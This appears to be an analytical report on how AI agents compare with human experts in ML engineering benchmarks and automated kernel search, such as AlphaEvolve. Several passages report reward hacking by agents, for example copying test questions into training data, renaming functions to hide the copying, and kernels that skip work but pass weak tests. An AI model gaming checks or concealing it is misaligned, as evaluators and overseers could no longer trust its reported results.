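The crossover also appeared in *PaperBench* (2025), where the agent worked continuously, which suggests that METR's pooling of short runs was not the only cause. *PaperBench* tests how well people and agents can reproduce published AI research. The experts worked part-time for up to four weeks, and o1 made one continuous run of 36 hours. The model was ahead early on, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Most of o1's progress came in its first hour. So the agents of that period, or at least o1, made little use of extra time even when they didn't have to start over.

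More recent agents use time better. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five long engineering tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model worked either once for the full time limit or twice for half of it, submitting whichever of the two shorter runs scored better on the cases it could see. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher out of 100, and it was still 3.4 points ahead when the researchers picked the better short run with hindsight. These models gained more from continuing a run than from starting a second one, unlike the agent in the stylised example.

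The benefit may not extend to less structured work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found no sign that longer runs gave better results among 105 submissions on open research problems. However, the agents decided how long to work, and an agent may run longer because it is stuck.

### Few tasks, unfamiliar code and a visible score

With only seven tasks, one lucky result or badly designed task can move the average by a lot. A commenter in the forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* made this objection about OpenAI's o3, whose poor RE-Bench result rested on only five tasks. The objection is strong against rankings of models with similar scores, but weaker against the main result, because the swing from the agents' fourfold lead to a twofold deficit is large and PaperBench found the same reversal on different work.

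The experts were also new to the code, which probably matters more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. METR could compare times on only four problems, all of them ordinary software repairs, so the ratio may not carry over to RE-Bench. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of the same paper, that RE-Bench tasks require less background knowledge than work in the middle of a larger project.

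Still, a person who spends much of the two hours working out what the code does will score close to zero, while an agent that reads the same files in seconds gains a large lead that doesn't come from engineering skill. An engineer inside an AI company would already know the code, so the agents' lead at two hours would probably have been smaller, and the engineer would probably have overtaken them sooner.

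Two other features of the design may have affected the human scores. RE-Bench compared agents working alone with experts who could use AI assistants, which may have raised the experts' scores. METR also asked the experts for a good score at two hours and the best possible score at eight. This double goal may have lowered their scores at both points, since someone who goes for quick gains may neglect a slower but better approach.

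For this report's question, the most serious limitation of RE-Bench is that agents could see their scores. One command returned their current score and another listed their earlier ones. Agents could try a change, check the score and keep or discard the change, and best-of-*k* used the same score to choose the winning run. An engineer working on a kernel can get similar feedback by timing it, but much other ML engineering provides no such feedback.

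METR's staff noticed that agents without clear feedback often could not tell whether their solution was right. Cole and colleagues later measured a related problem and found that finished work scored on average 18 points lower on hidden cases than on cases the agents had been able to examine. Choosing among eight attempts by the visible score still helped, but only about half as much as choosing by the hidden score. In RE-Bench, the score used to choose the best attempt is also the final result, which makes repeated attempts look more useful than they would be in most engineering work.

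A visible score also encourages reward hacking. METR reviewed some of DeepSeek-R1's runs by hand and found no cheating, but it had caught other models using prohibited functions or storing results so that their code seemed faster than it was.

### Fast chess came before slow chess

Chess programs also beat the best player under short time limits first. In August 1994, the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a London tournament in which each player had 25 minutes per game. Deep Blue first beat him in a slow game in February 1996 and did not win a match against him until 1997. Agents that beat human experts when both have two hours, but lose when both have 32, could be at the stage chess programs had reached in 1994.

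ML engineering has further to go from that point than chess had. A slow chess game gives each player a few hours, less than ten times as long as Kasparov had in London. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, more than 80 times RE-Bench's two-hour budget. Because slow chess has the same rules as fast chess, a program can move from one to the other by getting better at the same thing. But a month of engineering includes work that a two-hour task leaves out, such as deciding what to measure, and an agent may need abilities for it that short tasks never tested.

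The 2024 result fits the history of self-driving equally well if the crossover stayed where it was afterward. We therefore can't tell from this one measurement whether AI's record in machine-learning engineering looks like its record in games or in self-driving.

Later results on the same tasks suggest that the crossover moved. METR's 2025 paper set each task's pass mark at the average score of experts who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles pass rates from METR's published run logs. It lists rates of about 1% for o1-preview (released in September 2024), 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026).

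If METR kept the same pass marks and gave the agents no more time than the experts, Opus 4.6 almost always matched what an average expert achieves in a full working day. In that case, experts would now need more than a few hours to overtake the agent. But the page doesn't break scores down by time budget, so it doesn't show when people would overtake the agent, if they would at all. A pass also doesn't show that an agent can beat the best expert, which is the standard in games. By 2026 the tasks had been public for more than a year, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

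These results give two possible starting dates for timing ML engineering in the same way as games and driving. The first is 2024, when agents beat experts within two hours on tasks that METR had chosen and a program scored. Counting from then, ML engineering has already taken the two years that Go took from start to finish, but not the nine that chess took. The second is late 2025 or early 2026, when agents began to match a full day's work. Counting from then, little time has passed, but the later date makes more sense to anyone who gives little credit for beating people who were still reading the code.

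## Later tests with longer budgets and human reference results

To find out whether experts still overtake agents on longer work, researchers would have to give both the same task for days and record their scores along the way. The main tests of 2025 and 2026 do this only for agents. For the human comparison, they use an estimate of how long a person needs, an expert's finished solution, the results of old contests, or a product that a company's engineers built. These tests suggest that experts now need more time to overtake agents on work with a clear score, but they don't show how much more.

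### A training script that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the same test each time it releases a model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make the code 4 times as fast. traeai's *Anthropic新模型Mythos Preview实现52倍AI代码加速,远超人类专家4倍上限*, a Chinese page that tracks AI companies' announcements, repeats these figures along with a correction. Anthropic had first dated the Opus 4 result to May 2024 instead of May 2025, which made the increase appear to take almost two years rather than 11 months.

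In May 2025, a person given a working day could still beat Anthropic's newest model at this task. By the following April, its newest model was far ahead of what a person does in a day. The human figure is the time experts need to reach 4 times. The headline on traeai's page wrongly treats 4 times as the most they can achieve.

At a constant pace, a person would need roughly 11 to 23 hours to match the newer result, a 52-fold speed-up. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings and takes a person 4 to 8 hours, so each doubling takes 2 to 4 hours. A 52-fold speed-up is about 5.7 doublings (log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7). The real figure is probably higher because engineers usually find the easiest improvements first, and some engineers might never match it.

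Anthropic designed the test, ran it and published the result, and it has a commercial interest in a large number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies. That may well be right, but outsiders then have to take the number on trust.

### Why a full training system would gain much less

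A speed-up depends on the starting code as much as on the improved version. Simple code for training a small model may leave most of the computer idle, whereas engineers have already spent years improving the code for a company's largest training runs. If such code already runs at 40% of its chips' maximum arithmetic speed, nobody can make it more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

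Unlike a small program, a large system also needs thousands of chips to exchange results, load data and recover when one of them fails. If calculation takes 70% of a run and an agent makes that part 52 times as fast, the whole run becomes only about 3.2 times as fast, by the formula used earlier for research projects.

Some changes that work on a small model make a large one learn worse, and engineers may find this out only after an expensive run. Anthropic's result is good evidence that agents have become much better at speeding up code, but it is not a reliable guide to how much faster the company can train its next model.

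### Beating an expert's finished solution

*Autolab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' solutions with human ones. Senior researchers and engineers contributed 36 tasks based on problems from their own work. Seven tasks involve developing AI models, four involve kernels for graphics chips, and the rest are ordinary systems programming and puzzles. An agent gets 2 to 12 hours to improve code that works but is deliberately poor. Its score is scaled against the human solution, which it never sees.

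On tasks about speed, if the starting code takes time *B*, the human solution takes *R* and the agent's takes *m*, the agent scores

½ × log(*B*/*m*) / log(*B*/*R*),

with a maximum of 1. Matching the human solution earns 0.5. On tasks with a naturally bounded measure of quality, matching it earns 1 and an agent can't score any higher.

One task asks for a faster version of attention, the calculation by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. The starting code took 750 milliseconds and the human solution took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds in about 40 minutes, after 44 rounds of changing and timing the code, which works out to a score of about 0.93. Its code was about 42 times as fast as the starting code but less than 6 times as fast as the human solution, so most of the 42-fold speed-up came from the slowness of the starting code.

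Opus 4.6 had the best average across all categories, 0.68, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50. These averages mix the two scales, so they don't show whether agents beat the experts. On systems programming, which is mostly about speed, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.67. If the human solution is 10 times as fast as the starting code, that score means the agent's code is about 22 times as fast. On kernels for graphics chips, Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.38, or about 6 times as fast on the same assumption, well short of the human solution.

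In June and July 2026, Li and colleagues ran the newer Opus 4.7 on the same 36 tasks, and it averaged 0.739, up from 0.68. They used a different scaffold, so the rise is too small to attribute to the model alone. When Xu and colleagues tried several scaffolds on 25 of the tasks, one model's average went from 0.21 to 0.64 without any change to the model.

An agent can also beat these solutions without beating the best engineer. Xu and colleagues required each human solution to be clearly better than the starting code, usually at least 10 times as fast in systems programming, but not to be the best possible. The agents are cheap compared with an engineer's pay, though. Li and colleagues put the average cost of a run at about $90 for Opus 4.7, the strongest model they tested.

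### Competing with a company's own engineers

Agents do much worse when they have to match the work of a whole team. A newly trained language model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Companies turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this job with four small models and seven skills, one model and one skill at a time. Each agent had 10 hours, one powerful AI chip and internet access, but no starting code or training data.

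The best agent, Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had tuned scored 51.1%. The average gives more weight to skills on which the developers gained less, so that each skill contributes equally to the gap between 7.5% and 51.1%. The agent therefore closed an average of (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap on each skill.

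Even this overstates what the training achieved, because the untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues included a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Skill | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Tuned by Opus 4.6 | Tuned by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
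| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Contest mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

Nearly all of the agent's advantage over the prompts with examples comes from one skill, calling software tools, which means writing a request to another program in exactly the right form. On the other six skills, ten hours of work by the best agent did about as well as putting a few examples in the prompt. The science result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 25%.

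But scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to put its answer in the right format. They think approaching 50% will take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

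The comparison puts the agent at a large disadvantage in computing time, because it gets ten chip-hours and developers spend thousands on post-training. But the agent can concentrate on one skill, while developers have to produce a model that is good at many. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for instance, tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling tools, against 67% for Google's own version. The agent's version is better for a company that needs only this skill, but Google was trying to build a general assistant.

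MLE-bench instead compares AI agents with the human results of 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. By 2025 an agent with an advanced scaffold had done well enough for a medal in up to 47% of the contests, according to Rank and colleagues. A medal means a place near the top, not necessarily first. Kaggle's organisers had also prepared the data and chosen the measure of success in advance, which can be a large part of an ordinary engineering job.

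### Do agents keep improving over a long run?

The crossover would come much later for an agent that improves steadily for days than for one that makes most of its progress in the first hour. The largest study of how agents improve over long runs is *EdgeBench* (2026), by the AI research group ByteDance Seed, which has 134 tasks in science, machine learning, software, mathematics, office work and games. ByteDance ran each of five models three times on every task, for 12 hours per run, and continued some runs for 28 or 72 hours. The agents could test their own work and also submit it to a hidden scorer for feedback.

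Progress on a single task was irregular. Some runs improved smoothly, some stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and others got worse. Once ByteDance averaged the best score so far over all 134 tasks, however, the result was a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^β).

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*_max is the score that the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time at which it reaches half of *S*_max, and β determines how steeply it rises around that point. With invented values of 4 hours for *t*_mid and 1 for β, an agent reaches 50% of *S*_max after 4 hours, 75% after 12, 90% after 36 and 95% after 76. Agents keep improving, but each further gain takes much longer than the one before.

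The curve fits extremely closely, with an R² of 0.998, partly because the best score so far can only rise and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points out of 100 against 0.39, so the exact formula is uncertain. The general pattern of slowing gains is well supported. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within one point on average, which is stronger evidence than the R².

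ByteDance explains the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. In the simplest version, an agent that has completed a share *x* of them progresses at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. This gives the formula above if time is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. But choosing that scale already assumes that agents slow down as the hours pass, so the theory only partly explains why they do.

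Other tests point to more ordinary causes. Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted an agent's final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. GPT-5.4 often stopped after a little exploration, with most of its time unused, and averaged only 0.36. Other models spent so long thinking between actions that they ran out of time before submitting anything. About one in four runs by the 11 main models scored zero (302 of 1,188), a few of them because of server faults.

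A run from *PostTrainBench* shows how an agent can waste time even when it keeps track of it. Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a model's Python coding and started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. Training timed out after nearly 6 hours, 38% complete. The agent then switched to 20,000 examples, fixed an unrelated error and finished with a score of 37.3%, up from zero. It recovered well, but an engineer would probably have estimated the training time before starting.

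On average, Opus 4.5 stopped improving in that test after about 5 hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving after 10. Rank and colleagues also tried giving agents 20 hours but abandoned the experiment because many stopped before using 10.

Agents held on to their gains better when writing faster kernels than when developing AI models. Li and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 for keeping its best result and recovering from changes that made things worse. The average was 0.92 for kernels and 0.74 for model development. The order was reversed for producing changes that ran correctly, with 0.85 for kernels and 0.99 for model development. Noise between training runs may partly explain why agents lost more of their gains in model development, since it can lead an agent to build on a change that was merely lucky.

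Agents may also run out of ideas. Li and colleagues had language models judge whether each model's best solution to each task used a new approach. The judges counted only three of the 252 solutions as new. The rest adapted or combined known techniques, and an agent that has tried those has few ways left to improve. Engineers also rely mostly on known techniques, so this doesn't by itself mean that a person would do better in the same time.

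*EdgeBench* found that agents did better in continuous runs than in independent restarts, which matches the OWE-Bench result. It also found that agents retained more when the model could see a longer record of its work. The best-of-*k* method used for RE-Bench would therefore underestimate what recent agents can do with a long time budget.

### Public solutions and cheating

An agent can score well because it has seen the answer before. Kaggle winners often publish their methods, and models learn from text on the internet, so a medal on MLE-bench may be partly due to memorization. Techniques for speeding up small training programs are also widely available, and Anthropic has used the same test for model after model. Knowing published techniques is useful in a real job too, but an agent may not do as well on code unlike anything public, which is where Karpathy found agents weakest in 2025.

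Reward hacking is a more serious problem because the score may reflect no useful work. In *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also broke the rules most often. A language model acting as a judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for cheating. In some of these, the agent had copied test questions into the training data, and in one it had renamed functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the judge caught did not raise the 23.2% average. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

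The results for calling tools need particular caution. The part of that test's public dataset labelled "train" contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% result, trained three of the four models on them. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but agents came closest to the developers on the skill where cheating was easiest.

Xu and colleagues took more precautions. They hid the final test inputs, gave a zero to any agent that changed protected files, and had another agent search each task for shortcuts before using it. Even so, the researchers kept finding new tricks by the agents during the evaluation and had to repair the scorers. For Anthropic's training script, the obvious shortcut is to do less training, so the speed-up is only as reliable as the check that the finished model is equally good.

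Cheating can make a result hard to interpret even when the evaluators know about it. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

### How far has the crossover moved?

On Anthropic's task, the crossover has clearly moved to a longer budget. A person would have overtaken Opus 4 within 8 hours, but would need more than 8 hours to overtake Mythos Preview, and at least 11 to 23 by the rough calculation above. Rising pass rates on RE-Bench and Opus 4.6's lead over the human solutions in systems programming also suggest that the crossover is moving later. *EdgeBench* reports that how fast the leading agents learn during a task has roughly doubled every three months since September 2025. Human engineers have not sped up nearly that fast, so the crossover on such tasks is probably still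 moving.

The games comparison predicts this result, but so far it has appeared only on tasks that last about a day or less and have an automatic scorer. The driving comparison also allows for such progress but predicts that it will stall on longer work. The tests can't settle the question for longer work because their human references lack the information we would need.

| Test | Human reference | What we would need to know |
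|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training script | 4 to 8 hours for a fourfold speed-up | A person's speed-up after several days |
| AutoLab tasks | One finished solution per task | An expert's score after the same 2 to 12 hours |
| PostTrainBench | Models tuned by the developers' teams | An engineer's score with 10 hours and one chip |
| MLE-bench | Contestants' final results | How many hours the contestants worked |
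| EdgeBench | Hours of expert effort per task, 57 on average | An expert's score at each point in those hours |

At 57.2 hours per task, filling the last gap with one expert attempt at each of the 134 EdgeBench tasks would take about 7,700 hours, or 46 months of full-time work. ByteDance's agents worked for roughly 38,000 hours in the same study, but the company could run many of them at once.

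## Automated search for faster kernels, algorithms and training recipes

An AI company that needs a faster kernel only has to know whether an agent's code runs faster than the code it already uses, not whether the agent would beat an engineer in the same number of hours. Google has tested code from AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, against the existing code on its own systems.

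AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and an automatic scorer selects which versions to keep. It had to beat code written by engineers who were not limited to two or eight hours, so its results avoid the main weakness of the timed tests. But people chose each problem and built each scorer, so the results are limited evidence about the rest of an engineer's job.

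### How AlphaEvolve works

To start an AlphaEvolve search, a person supplies a written description of the problem, a program that already runs, and a scorer. The starting program can be crude but must be complete, and the person marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The scorer, which AlphaEvolve cannot edit, runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) then picks an earlier program from its database to improve, along with a few others as sources of ideas. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model, which outputs a piece of the existing code and a replacement for it. AlphaEvolve makes the replacement, runs the new program through the scorer, stores the result in the database and repeats the process.

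One illustration is a routine task for an ML engineer, improving a program that trains a model to recognise images. The language model suggests a larger network and a different method for adjusting the network's weights, and the scorer trains the new version to see whether its accuracy goes up.

AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs because, if it always picked the best one so far, it would soon be making tiny changes to a single design. One method it draws on sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program stays in the collection even when a long one scores higher. Another splits the programs into groups that develop separately for a while.

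AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer and better ones. Users could save computing time by ordering the tests by difficulty, so that only programs that passed the easy tests went on to those that take more computing. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions from its models, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions. The smaller number made it practical to use up to 100 hours of computing to score one candidate.

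Novikov and colleagues also ran a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse on both problems they tried. Similarly, agents in the long tests of 2026 gained more from continuing a run than from starting again.

### What it improved at Google

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power sits idle, and that power is then wasted until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine a score of

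−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A machine that would give up half of each scores −3. One that would give up 10% of its processing power and 80% of its memory scores about −9.

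Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it everywhere. Later measurements show that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in use for more than a year.

In a second project, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. A chip splits large matrices into smaller blocks, or tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule, timing each version on Google's AI chips with half of the matrix shapes that staff used, while the researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with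 the engineers' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, although the announcement says it replaced weeks of engineering.

AlphaEvolve could do little harm in either project. Borg's rule only ranks machines that Borg has already checked can run the job, and a tile size affects a kernel's speed but not its output. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't produce a wrong answer. Google therefore got useful work out of AlphaEvolve without having to make it as reliable as a driverless car.

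AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, by editing compiler-generated code that engineers don't normally touch. It made one version of the kernel 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement). That version was used to run a model already in use, so the gain did not speed up training. The edits also needed more checking. The system compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

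The fourth result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip, but the company's design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the practical gains impressive, though he says he lacks the expertise and the details to judge them. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he asks DeepMind to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing its successes and failures took. Without data on the failures, we know that AlphaEvolve can beat expert-written code, but not how often it does.

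### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23). For the whole training run to get 1% shorter, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the run (1/18.7). If Google instead meant that the running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share of the run was 4.3%.

The kernel's share also sets a ceiling on what further work on it can achieve.

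| Speed of the kernel compared with the engineers' version | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

Each improvement also reduces the time the next one can save. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save only 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel now takes up less of the run. If AlphaEvolve made every part of training 23% faster, the run would be only 18.7% shorter.

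A 1% saving cuts more than 14 hours from a 60-day training run. Novikov and colleagues point out that it is also a case of Gemini speeding up its own training. But if each new Gemini model cut training time by only another 1%, it would take 69 models to halve it. Faster progress would require finding savings in many parts of training at once, or training better models with the same amount of computing.

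### The 48-multiplication result

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two four-by-four matrices. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, and Novikov and colleagues wrote that finding such a method had been an open problem for 56 years.

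*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the mathematics program Maple, objected that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48, and that Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method rests on the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The right-hand side has more multiplications than the left, but the last two each involve only one matrix, so a program can compute them once and reuse them across entries of the answer. For four-by-four matrices, this takes 48 multiplications in all, with 8 within the first matrix, 8 within the second and 32 that combine the two.

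Multiplying out the brackets gives the term *b*₂*a*₂, while the left-hand side has *a*₂*b*₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but not generally for matrices, so the identity fails when the *a*s and *b*s are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so a program can apply it repeatedly to large matrices, as with Strassen's. Novikov and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote. The post accepts that the new method is an advance on Strassen's, and the dispute is mostly about one overstated sentence.

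For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a program can apply the method six times over, which takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method (a ratio of (48/49)⁶). But it also takes many more additions. By the post's count, a four-by-four product takes 1,264, compared with 318 for Strassen's method, before either method is simplified. Davis also objected that the method uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply. Mathematicians have since found a version with 48 multiplications that needs only fractions, but the additions remain a problem. According to the post, the school method is usually the fastest in practice because it makes better use of a computer's memory.

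The result therefore probably has no effect on how fast anyone trains a model, and the much less famous tile-size rule has been far more useful. But it is good evidence that automated search can beat a human record on a problem with an exact score, as programs did in Go. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists finding a method with 47 or fewer multiplications as an unsolved problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*.

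### Kernel search after AlphaEvolve

Other developers soon built their own versions of the system. One of them, OpenEvolve, is free to use, and *Kernel-Smith* (2026) adapts it to write kernels for graphics chips. The largest use described in detail is at Meta.

Meta runs more than 1,500 models to choose advertisements, on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on chips of its own design. A kernel written for one kind of chip won't run well on another, and writing one takes an expert two to eight weeks. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a search system that writes kernels for hundreds of these models and has cut the work from weeks to hours. A language model proposes a kernel, and the system checks and times it. The score is the standard version's running time divided by the new kernel's, or zero if the new kernel gives wrong answers.

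The Meta team reports that its new kernels achieve speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch, a popular software library with ready-made code for common operations. The team also describes its kernels as competitive with the work of experts, but a speed-up over PyTorch can't confirm that, because PyTorch may be very slow on an unusual operation.

Even a kernel of average quality can be valuable to Meta if none existed before, because it removes the need to send work to other machines. When a model contains an operation that has no kernel for the company's own chip, Meta may have to run that step on separate machines with ordinary processors. In one case where it did so, the slowest 1% of requests took 97 milliseconds or more, compared with 61 when everything after the user's device ran on the AI chip.

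Meta's chip also tests Karpathy's 2025 complaint that agents were poor at code unlike anything on the internet. Because Meta keeps the chip's design private, language models have been trained on almost no code for it. KernelEvolve makes up for this by looking up notes on the chip's limits in a library and adding them to the prompt. So agents can overcome this weakness, at least when someone has written down the information they need.

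Amazon's system has had a more independent check, on NVIDIA's public benchmark SOL-ExecBench, which has 235 kernel-writing problems taken from 124 real models. NVIDIA tests every kernel and times it on its own hardware. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 11, 2026, Amazon's kernels ranked first on the three leaderboards it had entered publicly. Across the 209 problems on those leaderboards, they were 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline, an optimized PyTorch version.

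NVIDIA also calculates how long a perfect kernel would take if the chip ran at its physical limit. With *b* for the baseline's time, *s* for the time at the limit and *k* for the new kernel's time, the score is

(*b* − *s*) / ((*k* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*)).

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Amazon averaged 0.82 on single operations, and a kernel with that score has removed about 78% of the time that could in principle be saved. Kernel writing thus has a fixed limit against which to measure both people and machines, which Go lacks. But NVIDIA designed the benchmark for kernels written by AI agents, so first place doesn't show how Amazon's kernels would compare with those of NVIDIA's best engineers.

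The Amazon team gave its agents a shared archive of every correct kernel, including the slow ones, which were useful because a better design can be slower at first. On one problem, the speed-up over the baseline rose from 6.25× to 27.36× in 270 steps, though 76 of those steps left the kernel no faster or made it slower. As in the long runs described above, most of the progress came early, with the first 2% of candidates producing 81% of the gain across all problems.

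| System | Compared with | Speed | Who timed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, tile-size rule | The rule that Google's engineers wrote | 1.23 times | Google |
| KernelEvolve | PyTorch | 1.25 to 17 times | Meta |
| CompoundingKernel | NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch baseline | 4.40 times on average | NVIDIA |

Only the smallest number in the table is measured directly against experts' work, so the others don't show that AI is several times better than a kernel engineer. On the AutoLab tasks, which include experts' solutions, Claude Opus 4.6 on average fell well short of the human kernels for graphics chips.

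### Speed-ups that disappear under stricter tests

A search that runs thousands of programs through a scorer will also find the scorer's mistakes. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines such mistakes in KernelBench, a popular set of 250 problems that compares AI-written kernels with PyTorch. Under the original rules, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under stricter rules, its kernels were only 0.88 times as fast, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average.

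Most of the drop came from a faster baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices faster with slightly less precision, and PyTorch users can switch this mode on with one line of code. The original benchmark left it off. Switching it on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems, and showed that kernels that had looked clever were doing what any user could do with that line.

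The rest came from kernels that skipped work. The benchmark tested them only on small positive numbers. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged, which gave the right answer on every test and a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues exposed such shortcuts by adding tests with negative, larger and much smaller numbers.

They gave each model five separate attempts at a problem and no chance to time its code and improve it. Their results therefore don't show that search systems fail to beat PyTorch, and NVIDIA's timings of Amazon's kernels suggest that good search systems do beat it. However, their results cast doubt on any claim that relies on the original tests. For example, the Meta team reports that KernelEvolve passed all 250 KernelBench problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2025.

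*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, found a different fault in the same benchmark. The test program computed the correct answer first and left it in the memory where the new kernel's output would go. A kernel that did only part of the work could pass because the rest of the correct answer was already there. Such a fault is especially harmful in training because it rewards a model for writing incomplete kernels.

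NVIDIA's benchmark has the same problem. Its designers rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking in their own trials with agents. Qu and colleagues also caught their agents cheating and added new checks before submitting anything. They replaced one kernel that ran 1.62 times as fast as the baseline and passed its tests on every input size, because it gave wrong answers for extreme values. The replacement ran at about half the baseline's speed.

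Here kernel work starts to look like driving. Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and the agents write them faster than anyone can read them. A company therefore has to rely on its tests, which can miss an input that turns up once in a million runs. The danger is smaller than on the road because the company can go back to the old kernel, but it may not notice the fault until a training run has gone wrong.

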